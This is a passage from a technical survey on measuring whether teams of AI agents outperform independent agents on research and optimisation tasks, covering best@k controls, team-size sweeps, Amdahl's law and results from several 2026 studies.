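When agents have both a development score and a held-out score, the experimenter should rank the runs by development score and put their held-out scores into the formula. Picking the winner by its held-out score would give the separate agents help that nobody has in practice. Suppose the five numbers above are development scores, and the held-out scores are the same except that the top run gets 6 instead of 9. Best@2 then falls from 7.1 to 5.9.

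### Two ways to state the gain

Averaging team@k over several teams gives a coordination gain in the task's units. Researchers also report the *equivalent number of independent agents*, the smallest number of separate agents whose best result would match the team's. Dividing that number by team size gives a multiplier. On Graph Node Classification, the average team scores 2.3 standard deviations above the average agent. Matching that would take about 55 separate agents if scores are normally distributed, which gives a multiplier of 5.5.

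Sometimes no realistic number of separate agents is enough to match a team. On a task to write a machine-checkable version of a hard theorem in analysis, teams of ten agents averaged 23.2, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0. The team average is imprecise because it covers only about ten teams, whose scores had a standard deviation of 15.7, but matching it may well take more than 100 separate agents.

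A multiplier can also make a small gain look large. If the scores of separate agents have a standard deviation of only one point, a team that beats best@10 by one point matches the best of more than 100 separate agents. Reporting the coordination gain next to the multiplier prevents this misunderstanding.

### A direct test of communication

Park and colleagues compared teams with separate agents on four kinds of task. In their teams, identical agents start together with the same prompt and no manager. Each agent claims a numbered folder and writes down an approach that no teammate has taken. The prompt tells agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if its measured result is clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of their own. After three attempts without improvement, an agent should switch to a different kind of method.

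| Task | Model | Time per agent | Separate runs | Team runs | Separate result | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, share of 25 games finished | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Limited by actions | 64 per game | 20 teams of three per game | 1.4% (best@3) | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, share of 25 games finished | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Limited by actions | The same 64 | 20 teams of five per game | 2.2% (best@5) | 8.0% |
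| Packing shapes, share of area filled | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 60 | 20 teams of three | 0.883 (best run) | 0.945 (best run) |
| Packing shapes, share of area filled | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Up to 72 hours | 12 | 2 teams of four | 0.891 (best run) | 0.910 (best run) |
| Packing shapes, share of area filled | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 72 hours | 12 | 2 teams of four | 0.893 (best run) | 0.922 (best run) |
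| Compressing a digit classifier, bytes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 4 | 1 team of four | 3,160 (best@4) | 1,957 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, share of 89 tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Set by each task | 4 per task | 2 teams of two per task | 62.4% (best@2) | 60.7% |

The evidence is strongest on ARC-AGI-3, where there are many runs of both kinds. These games are easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so Park and colleagues used an older one so that a difference could show. At least one team of five finished four of the 25 games. The last column of the next table gives the result of the pass-or-fail formula for each game.

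| Game | Separate agents that finished | best@5 | team@5 | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 of 64 | 39.9% | 100% | 59 |
| LP85 | 0 of 64 | 0% | 65% | More than the pool can show |
| AR25 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 20% | 13 |
| SB26 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 15% | 10 |
| Average over all 25 games | | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The coordination gain is 5.8 percentage points, and two games, FT09 and LP85, account for about 87% of it. The difference on both games is far too large to be luck. Teams also got further on games that nobody finished. The average furthest level reached was higher for teams of five on 18 of the 25 games and lower on seven, by at most 0.85 levels.

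The equivalent number, 33, is much less certain than the gain. AR25 and SB26 each had only one successful separate agent, and those two runs supply about half of the best@33 score. Matching the team would have taken all 64 agents in the pool if either run had failed, and even 64 would not have been enough if both had. One more success on AR25 would have lowered the number to 26. A multiplier based on such rare events needs a margin of error, which Park and colleagues do not give.

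Park and colleagues found that matching a team of five took 33 separate agents, or 6.6 times as many, but only 4.9 times as many output tokens. The multiplier is smaller in tokens because team members write more than separate agents. For teams of three, it was 4.3 in agents and 3.8 in tokens. The token multiplier also depends on how tokens are counted. By the end of the runs, five team members had written nearly twice as much as five separate agents, so 33 separate agents that also ran to the end would have written only about 3.5 times as much as the team.

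Park and colleagues also report the average score of a team's members. They scored agents on how few moves they needed, mainly by squaring the ratio of a person's moves to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. A lone agent averaged 3.8%, and the best of five separate agents averaged 8.8%. The average member of a team of five reached 8.9%. Extra attempts cannot explain this gain over a lone agent, because the average includes every member, not just the best.

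### The longer runs

The results on the packing task are impressive but harder to interpret. Agents write a program that arranges up to 10,000 small shapes in a rectangle with as little empty space as possible. Before this experiment, four Opus agents with a shared memory held the best published score, 0.894.

Park and colleagues compared the best of 60 separate runs with the best of 20 teams of three. Each side used 180 agent-hours, so neither had more chances. But this compares two record scores, not team@3 with best@3. They do not report how well the average team did, and one excellent team and 19 mediocre ones would have produced the same result. The longer Sonnet runs suggest that luck played a large part, because the better of two teams of four with up to 72 hours reached only 0.910. However, the teams won the long comparisons with both models, even though the separate agents had the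 advantage of numbers, 12 to eight.

The three-hour record shows how a team can improve an idea that a lone agent might also have. The winning team set the record by maximising contact between shapes. The strongest separate agent also tried this method but did not develop it as far in three hours. In the winning team, the second agent's faster version could try every rotation of each piece, and a third agent extended it to count contact with the walls of the rectangle.

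In the digit-compression task, a program had to be at least 99.4% accurate to count. Four agents working separately finished with programs of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 bytes. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best human solution of 2,461 bytes, which Park and colleagues made by compressing an open-source model.

The team's log shows how the agents combined their work. One agent found a compact design of 5,329 bytes, and its three teammates adopted it within ten minutes. Later, the same agent shrank the main part of the network, but its complete program was 1,993 bytes when the team's best was already 1,970. A rule that kept only the best program would have discarded this one. Instead, the agent joined the part it had shrunk to a teammate's smaller final layer. The result was 1,959 bytes, and another agent trimmed it to 1,957.

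The experiment included only one team, so it doesn't show how often a team would do this well. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high for both groups, because agents could repeatedly check whether a candidate program passed on the test images. The team's final program passed by one image out of 10,000.

### Why checked steps matter

Park and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Suppose a task has *m* steps, and agent *i* would need time *X<sub>ij</sub>* to make the discovery at step *j*. Separate agents finish when one of them has completed every step alone. In a team, all agents move on as soon as any of them makes the next discovery:

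$$T_{\text{separate}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}$$

If one agent would take one hour for the first step and five for the second, and another would take four and two, either one alone would need six hours. Together they would need three, with each doing the step it is faster at.

A team has no advantage over separate agents on a task with one step, but its advantage grows with the number of steps. The following example assumes that each step takes one agent an hour on average, and that an agent's chance of completing a step in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been searching. In three hours, the chance that at least one of five separate agents finishes a six-step task is 35%, while the chance that a team of five finishes it is 99.7%. If the team's members copy one another so much that the five search only as fast as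 two, the team's chance drops to 55%.

The model assumes that agents can recognise real progress and pass it on without any overhead. The first assumption often failed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the official grader runs only after the agents have stopped. In a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the check available to agents tested whether people could subscribe, but not whether announcements arrived or whether people could unsubscribe. An agent cannot reliably tell from such a check whether a teammate's version is better.

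A lone agent solved 52.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. A pair that communicated gained about eight percentage points over that, while two separate attempts gained about ten. Park and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because it rests on only two team attempts per task.

### A ladder of controls

Comparing a team with separate agents shows how much communication helps, but not which part of it helps. More controls can narrow this down. Each row in this table changes one thing from the row above, first the number of agents, then access to the best program, then open communication.

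| Set-up | What an agent can see | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its own work | |
| *k* independent agents | Its own work | Extra attempts |
| *k* agents that share only the best program | Also the group's best code and its score | Reuse of working code |
| *k* agents with full communication | Also ideas, failures, plans and criticism | Discussion |

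The last three set-ups should have the same number of agents, budget and starting instructions. The third is easy to add to most experiments, because the software can copy the best program into every agent's folder at regular intervals. If it does as well as full communication, the forum was unnecessary. Sharing only the best program might have done worse in the compression task, because the team's last big improvement used a program that was not the best.

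More structure can make a team's results worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, while the workers could not hear from one another. On all three tasks for which they report results, these teams did worse than separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to workers waiting for the manager. Researchers who tested only managed teams could easily have concluded that cooperation does not help.

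### AutoScientists

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested something close to the full ladder. Their system normally has six agents that run experiments and three *analysts* that propose them. All nine see the best program so far, a log of every experiment and a list of dead ends. They criticise proposals on a forum before any agent uses GPU time on them. They divide themselves into smaller teams, each with its own research direction, and regroup when progress stalls.

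Gao and colleagues tested this system with parts removed on four tasks. One was Karpathy's small-language-model task, where each experiment is a five-minute training run. The other three were predicting which drugs block a channel in the heart (hERG), how cells signal to one another, and how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma.

| Set-up | Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | hERG, AUC | Cell signalling, odds ratio | Plasma binding, correlation |
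|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.9790 | 0.800 | | |
| Independent agents | 0.9833 | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 |
| Shared record, no discussion | 0.9814 | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 |
| Full system | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 |

The full system has the best score on every task. In the third row, agents could see results, dead ends and queued experiments as well as the best program. This shared record accounts for almost the whole gain on cell signalling. On hERG and plasma binding, agents with a shared record but no discussion did worse than independent agents.

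On the language-model task, six independent agents did worse than one agent because the six had to divide 50 experiments among themselves, about eight each. Five of the six made the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. A control with 50 experiments per agent would have been much harder for the team to beat.

Gao and colleagues warn that the runs with parts removed lasted 50 experiments, while the full system's run lasted 71, so their final scores are not a controlled comparison. They also report that the full system had reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45. Its longer run therefore probably does not explain the gap on this task.

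A bigger problem is that the table has only one run for each set-up. Gao and colleagues repeated the full system three times on two of the tasks. On hERG it scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862, which averages 0.853, the same as the independent agents' single run. On the language-model task, the three runs finished at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. Their average of 0.9784 is still well ahead of the independent agents, but only 0.0006 ahead of the single agent. When Gao and colleagues let the single agent continue for 83 experiments, it reached 0.9773, slightly better than the team after 71, though the difference is within the noise.

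Besides communication, the independent agents in this experiment also lacked analysts and the chance to regroup. When Gao and colleagues kept communication but fixed the teams in advance, the result on the language-model task was also 0.9833. It improved to 0.9806 when agents chose their initial teams, and to 0.9794 when they were given the full system's initial teams. These are also single runs, but they suggest that a forum is of little use to agents stuck in badly chosen groups.

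Two further comparisons favour the team more clearly. In the first, a team and a single agent both started from a program that AutoScientists had improved to 0.9777, with the same list of dead ends. The team lowered the score to 0.9730 in 93 experiments, and the single agent found no improvement in 100. Each was run only once, but the difference is several times the noise. In the second, agents improved a method for predicting how mutations affect the binding of a coronavirus protein. Three team runs reached correlations of 0.834 to 0.841, all higher than the three single-agent runs, which reached 0.805 to 0.816 with the same number of experiments.

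Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the number of language-model tokens, and AutoScientists used more tokens than the single agent. Their results are therefore evidence that a team can choose better experiments when GPU time is the main constraint, but not that a team reaches a given score at a lower cost.

### AReaL-RSI and the missing control

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using four agents to speed up GPU programs. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared findings and had specialised roles.

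| Model and KernelBench task | Independent (ms) | Sharing (ms) | Sharing and roles (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

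Sharing alone produced faster programs in five of seven cases. In the other two, both with the weaker model, Luna, the programs were 31% and 13% slower. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program in every case.

The experiment does not show that sharing works when agents also have roles, because it lacks a control with four agents that have roles but do not share. Different roles push agents towards different approaches, which alone can raise best@4, so the whole advantage over independent agents might come from the roles.

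Zhou, Song and colleagues say they have not measured efficiency at matched compute, and they have no repeated runs to estimate uncertainty from. Their main comparison is even less informative about cooperation. On KernelBench, AReaL-RSI's average speedup was 32% to 37% higher than that of Codex-Goal, a rival system. But each AReaL-RSI researcher had an hour, while Codex-Goal had one hour in total, so extra attempts could account for much of the difference.

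### Where groups do not beat one agent

On shorter tasks, groups of agents often do no better than one. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten sets of questions in mathematics, coding, reading and similar skills. All seven used GPT-4.1 and the same tools, and each answered 3,302 questions in each of three runs.

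Only one of the six, EvoAgent, beat the single agent overall, with 79.7% correct against 76.7%. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points lower than the single agent. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still got fewer answers right.

The result depends on the task and the model. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching and reading files, three of the six systems beat the single agent when the model was GPT-4.1, but none did when it was the smaller Qwen3-32B. These were single runs, and two of the three leads were only one and three questions. The experiment also allowed the same number of steps in each call to an agent but did not match total tokens. Because the control was a single agent rather than best@k, even EvoAgent's lead may come partly from extra work.

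Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school-level maths problems on which ChatEval's first answer was easy to identify. Discussion changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones, which helps to explain why it did harm. The agents had no scorer to show which answer to keep. In the packing task, by contrast, an agent that breaks a good program sees the score fall, and the earlier version still counts.

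However, a reliable scorer does not guarantee that cooperation helps. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested groups on 11 optimisation tasks where a program scored every solution and agents could use the scores as they worked. Overall, no multi-agent method beat the single-agent methods, which included best-of-N, when budgets were equal.

Ann and colleagues found that agents' solutions became more alike after a single exchange of complete answers. The average distance between solutions, measured by content, fell from 0.315 to 0.229. An agent assigned to combine several proposals usually copied the best one, at least 80% of the time on five of seven tasks. Three methods based on exchanging complete solutions gave worse results than independent work in groups that mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, but small gains in groups of one model, whose solutions were similar to begin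 with.

Criticism helped when the mistake was easy to find. On a packing problem with a weight limit, debate between different models produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten for copies of one model. On a problem where agents had to avoid any three evenly spaced numbers, which are hard to spot in a long list, debate between different models produced a valid solution in none of ten runs, compared with six of ten for copies of one model.

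Park and colleagues' agents also read one another's solutions, and they did well. One likely reason is that they had more time. Ann and colleagues' agents exchanged answers over only a few rounds, so copying the leader used up much of their chance to try something else. An agent with hours left can copy a good program and then make dozens of its own changes. The instruction to keep some variation may also have slowed convergence.

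Cooperation therefore seems most likely to help when agents can check each improvement and have time to build on it. Park and colleagues' study gives some support for both conditions, because its teams had no advantage on Terminal-Bench, where feedback was poor, or early in their longer runs. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence. Ann and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs for most set-ups, and Fu and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Newer models might handle the same discussions better.

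A more direct test would keep the model and task the same and vary what agents share. Ann and colleagues propose comparing groups that share scores, descriptions of methods, reasons for failure, or verified summaries, as well as groups that combine solutions only late in the run. Comparing these with groups that exchange complete solutions, on a long task with a reliable scorer, would show whether agents need one another's code or only information about what has already failed.

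## Varying the number of agents

A comparison at one team size can't show whether a larger or smaller team would have done better. Testing this requires a *size sweep*, a series of runs that differ only in the number of agents or how they divide into teams.

### Two kinds of sweep

In the simplest sweep, every agent gets the same budget, so the total budget grows with team size. The curve shows the score that teams of each size reach by a deadline. Scores will usually rise with team size just because larger teams make more attempts, so the plot needs a second curve showing best@k, the best score among k agents working separately, for the same team sizes.

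The other kind of sweep keeps the total number of agents fixed and varies how they are grouped. A hundred agents can work separately, or as 20 teams of five, ten teams of ten, two teams of 50 or one team of 100. Agents communicate only within their own team, and the best team's result counts. If each agent has 12 hours, every point on the curve uses 1,200 agent-hours, so the curve shows how best to organise a fixed number of agents.

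The two sweeps can favour different team sizes. When Wang and colleagues had agents map what lies underground from gravity measurements, the average team of ten scored 22.3 and a team of 100 scored 27.5, so the larger team looks better with a fixed budget per agent. But ten teams of ten also use 100 agents in total, and the best of those teams scored 34.6.

### Speedup and Amdahl's law

Some tasks have a natural finishing line, and then the useful measure is how much sooner a group gets there. The *time-to-target speedup* of *N* agents is

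$$S(N) = \frac{T(1)}{T(N)}$$

where *T*(*N*) is the time *N* agents take to reach a fixed score. If one agent needs 12 hours and a team of ten needs three, the speedup is 4, although the team used 30 agent-hours instead of 12. The target should be a score that lone agents nearly always reach. A run that never gets there has no finishing time, and leaving such runs out would make lone agents look faster than they are.

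Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, sets a limit on speedup when part of the work has to happen in sequence. If *p* is the fraction of the work that agents can divide among themselves, then

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, with 90 spent on experiments that can run in parallel and 10 on steps that must be done in order. Ten agents need 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3. A hundred agents need 10.9 hours, a speedup of 9.2, and a thousand need 10.1 hours. The speedup always stays below 10 because the sequential steps take 10 hours regardless of the number of agents.

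*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks with their own tests. The researchers set the fraction of the work that could be divided among agents to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2 by varying how many tasks depended on one another. For five agents, the law gives maximum speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2, respectively.

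When software assigned the tasks in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order. On the most divisible jobs, the typical speedup was about 2.2, well below the limit for two of the three models. On the least divisible jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, to finish 1.13 times as fast.

When agents chose their own tasks, the median speedup over all jobs was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks that depended on work not yet done. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage was that agents spent less time waiting for a slow teammate.

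Research differs from these jobs because nobody knows beforehand how much work a discovery will take. Suppose a task needs one discovery, and each agent has the same constant chance of making it in any given minute. Then *N* agents that never communicate will, on average, make the discovery in 1/*N* of the time one agent would take. Evaluations of a team of *N* agents on a research task should therefore compare its speed with that of *N* separate agents as well as with that of one agent.

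A simulation can give a rough idea of the limits before anyone pays for a sweep. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models research as a graph of about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step becomes available once agents have finished all the steps it builds on, and its value is the highest value among those steps plus a random change. The share of changes that are improvements falls from about five in six near the start to about one in three in the deepest layer. The time per step rises from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last. Whenever an agent runs out of available steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on one. Chai scores each run on the share of steps finished and on the best value found.

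These settings imply a limit on speedup much like Amdahl's. The steps total roughly 3,000 units of work, and a chain from top to bottom takes about 94, so no group could finish the whole graph much more than 30 times as fast as one agent. Chai fitted the graph's shape to records of two real searches for training methods, one for a language model and one for an image generator. Two searches are a small sample, so the simulation is better suited to choosing which team sizes to test than to replacing the test.

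### A hundred agents in teams of ten

Wang and colleagues, whose results for single teams of ten appeared above, ran the most informative sweep on research tasks. They used 12 tasks from nine fields, including machine learning, geophysics, GPU programming and formal mathematics. All the agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and each worked for 12 hours, or six on a cybersecurity task. The study included about 100 separate runs and ten teams of ten per task, plus sweeps over other team sizes, and took about 95,000 agent-hours in total.

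The table compares two ways of using 100 agents. The scores are in each task's own units, and higher is always better. The last column comes from the statistical model described below.

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Measured gain | Gain the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity mapping | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% | −1% |
| Groundwater contamination | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% | +11% |
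| Graph Node Classification | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% | +13% |
| Ad placement | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% | −28% |
| Formal proof in analysis | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% | +223% |
| Balancing load across GPUs | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% | +6% |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% | −16% |
| Browser exploit | 6.00 | 7.00 | +17% | +21% |
| KDA kernel | 11.8 | 16.5 | +40% | +1% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% | −7% |
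| SwinMLP kernel | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32% | +13% |
| Cantilever design | 11.50 | 11.70 | +2% | −18% |

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27%, but more than half of that came from the formal proof task, and the median gain was about 13%.

The result for 100 agents depends on single runs, because the best of ten teams from a pool of ten is the highest score in the pool. The comparison at 50 agents is steadier because it averages over many possible sets of five teams and of 50 separate agents. At 50 agents, the teams won on 11 of the 12 tasks, though the difference on ad placement was 0.1 points.

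Separate agents also stopped improving sooner than teams did. Fifty separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. When the budget grew from ten agents to 20, each extra agent added 1.27% to the teams' score and 0.64% to the separate agents' score.

### One large team

On four of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested single teams of up to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working separately. Average scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents.

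Large teams probably lose variety. In one team of nine on the groundwater task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. But the evidence that 100 agents is too many is weak. Wang and colleagues ran only two teams of 100 on three of the tasks and had one scored run on the fourth. The shortened forum index may also have held the largest teams back.

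The best team size varied by task. On the KDA kernel task, scores rose and then fell with team size, as expected: 100 separate agents scored 11.8, twenty teams of five 13.9, ten teams of ten 16.5 and two teams of 50 14.5. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five scored 77.6, worse than separate agents, while both teams of 50 got the maximum score of 100. With smaller budgets of 20 to 50 agents, teams of three to five did best on three tasks, including the groundwater task and the formal proof. It is safer to conclude that some intermediate team size beats both extremes than that ten is the best size.

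### Why several small teams can win

Wang and colleagues explain the result with the bell-curve formula for best@k given earlier. To derive it, start with *N* draws from a standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *Φ*(*z*) be the chance that one draw is below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) the height of the curve at *z*. The largest draw is below *z* only if all *N* are, which has probability *Φ*(*z*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and averaging over that distribution gives its expected value:

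$$a_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Multiplying the same draws by *σ* and adding *μ* gives scores with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the expected best score is *μ* + *σa<sub>N</sub>*. For most *N*, the integral has to be solved numerically, which gives the values quoted earlier, such as 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. For large *N*, *a<sub>N</sub>* grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *N*).

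The same formula works for teams if each draw is a whole team. A budget of *B* agents buys *B*/*k* teams of size *k*, so the expected best is

$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k\,a_{B/k}$$

where *μ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ<sub>k</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of teams of size *k*.

On Graph Node Classification, single agents average 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten average 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents, the two predictions are

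$$\begin{aligned}
\text{100 separate agents:}\quad & 52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 = 81.7\\
\text{ten teams of ten:}\quad & 79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 = 92.1
\end{aligned}$$

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Separate agents gain 29.6 points from having 100 attempts, while the teams gain 13.1 from having ten. The teams therefore gain 16.5 points less, but they start 26.9 points higher. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gains nothing (*a*<sub>1</sub> is 0). It would be the best choice only if its average score exceeded 92.1.

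The formula also shows why teams become more attractive as budgets grow. If teams and single agents have the same standard deviation, teams of ten need a mean 1.30 standard deviations higher than single agents to match them at a budget of 20 agents. They need 0.97 at 100 agents and 0.73 at 1,000. The separate agents always have ten times as many attempts, but the extra attempts add less to the expected best score as the budget grows.

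### Where the model fails

For nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicts whether teams or separate agents win. For the other three (gravity mapping, ad placement and cantilever design), it predicts that teams lose, but they narrowly won.

On ad placement, for example, the formula predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 106.9, but the maximum is 100 and the measured best was 77.3. Some agents failed badly, which lowered the mean to 62.0 and raised the standard deviation to 17.9. The formula treats the scores as symmetrical, so it predicts successes as extreme as those failures.

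On the KDA kernel task, single agents' scores cluster just below 12, apparently because agents working alone rarely get past some obstacle. The model assumes a bell curve, which has no such ceiling, so it predicts 15.5 for the best of 100 agents, but the actual best was 11.8. As a result, it predicts a gain of only 1% for teams, when they gained 40%. It counts as correct on this task only because it predicts some gain.

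This test is also easy to pass, because the means and standard deviations come from the same runs as the results they predict. It shows how closely the scores follow a bell curve, but not whether the formula could predict a new experiment from a few pilot runs. Before using the formula that way, an experimenter should check whether several pilot runs share nearly the same top score. If they do, the formula will probably overestimate the benefit of extra attempts.

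### Managers, longer sessions and a stronger model

Using a team of equals is one of several ways to spend more on each attempt. Another is to give the team a manager, which worked poorly in this study. In the model's terms, the orchestrated teams described earlier cost as much as flat teams but had a lower mean.

Flat teams seldom produced a manager of their own. A single agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In one of these, an agent on a team of five divided up the groundwater search, settled disagreements with a test and told teammates when to submit. The others followed its instructions, and one spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth among the ten five-agent teams.

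By contrast, Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams did better with assigned work. The 20 tasks in their experiment were known from the start and software handed them out, so no agent had to wait for a manager to read reports and decide the next step. Assigning work probably helps when the parts of a job are known in advance, and much less when most of the job is finding those parts.

Another option is to let each agent work longer. Wang and colleagues tested this only on Graph Node Classification, by comparing scores halfway through their 12-hour runs with scores at the end. The average single agent had 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12, so the last six hours added almost nothing. A team of two, also using 12 agent-hours, had 57.4 after six hours. But the better of two separate agents had 57.6, so at this size the advantage came from the second attempt, not from communication.

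The pairs seemed to overtake the separate agents at larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best of ten pairs scored 75.5, while the best of 20 separate six-hour agents scored 71.4. However, there were only ten pairs, and the bell-curve formula predicts a slight lead for the separate agents. The agents also expected to have 12 hours and might have paced themselves differently if they had expected six. The result may not apply to other tasks, since long runs beat several short ones in ByteDance's EdgeBench experiment.

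A buyer could also spend the money on a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the formal proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while five Sol agents scored 47.9 for the same price. On Graph Node Classification, one Sol agent scored 83.0, higher than any Qwen result for the same money. Five Sol agents reached only 84.6 because their scores hardly varied, while three Qwen teams reached 86.9 for the same price.

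The Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks overall, but this provides little evidence about how to use Sol, because the experiment had no teams of Sol agents.

A repeat with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another stronger model, suggests that stronger agents gain less from working in teams on the same tasks. Teams beat separate agents at every budget on three of the eight tasks, though on one of those their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Three tasks were tied. Separate agents led by about a point on the formal proof, where Qwen teams had gained the most, and they led on the browser exploit until both sides reached the maximum score. Much of this is a ceiling effect, in which scores get too close to the maximum to show a difference.

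### When a single agent is already good

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers many more kinds of task, though with much smaller groups. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, set-up and benchmark. The main experiments used up to four agents, and a further sweep used up to nine. The six benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Some of the command-line tasks involve training models, and these are the only tasks close to AI research.

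All set-ups had the same total budget, so agents in larger groups each had less. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied enormously between tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrated group raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. In the Minecraft tasks, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, and dividing those steps only added messages.

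The best-known finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In its standardised units, the effect of adding agents is

$$0.040 - 0.236 \times \text{(single-agent success)}$$

which reaches zero at 0.17, or about 45% in ordinary terms. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be a long way from 45%. The 0.236 also loses statistical significance after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

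The rule still matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software-repair and command-line benchmarks. There are exceptions in both directions. Orchestrated groups did 19% worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, even though single agents averaged only 34%. On the office tasks, a group of equals did 6% better than a single agent, although the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. It is reasonable to treat the threshold as a warning about tasks with little room for improvement, but not to plan an experiment around its exact value.

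The study also differs from a research testbed in ways that put groups at a disadvantage. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, far less than in a 12-hour run. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so coordination quickly used up this small budget. The software joined the answers from each "independent" group together instead of choosing the best one, so these groups are not a best@k control. When a scorer can pick the best answer, a bad answer from one agent doesn't lower the group's score.

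### Flat curves and crowded teams

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 agents and found no gain in quality beyond 64. Average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents, 0.958 with 128 and 0.967 with 256. The differences between sizes were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.61), but groups of 256 cost 4.6 times as much as groups of 64.

A language model rated the written answers on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a score of 0.964 left room for a gain of only 0.036. The sweep also used the easiest of the study's four task levels, single-topic assignments such as reviewing the security of a software interface. About 45% of the 256 agents chose to do nothing. Dochkina's hardest tasks, on which groups of 32 and 64 averaged 0.614, left enough room to show a gain, but the sweep to 256 didn't include them. The flat curve therefore shows that these assignments didn't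 need more agents, and it has little bearing on research.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses an objective score but a very artificial task. Each agent has two assignments at a time, and each assignment needs four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and all are told to maximise the group's total. The score is the number of assignments the group completes in 20 rounds. Doubling the group from 10 to 20 agents also doubles the number of assignments available, so a group that coordinated equally well would complete twice as many.

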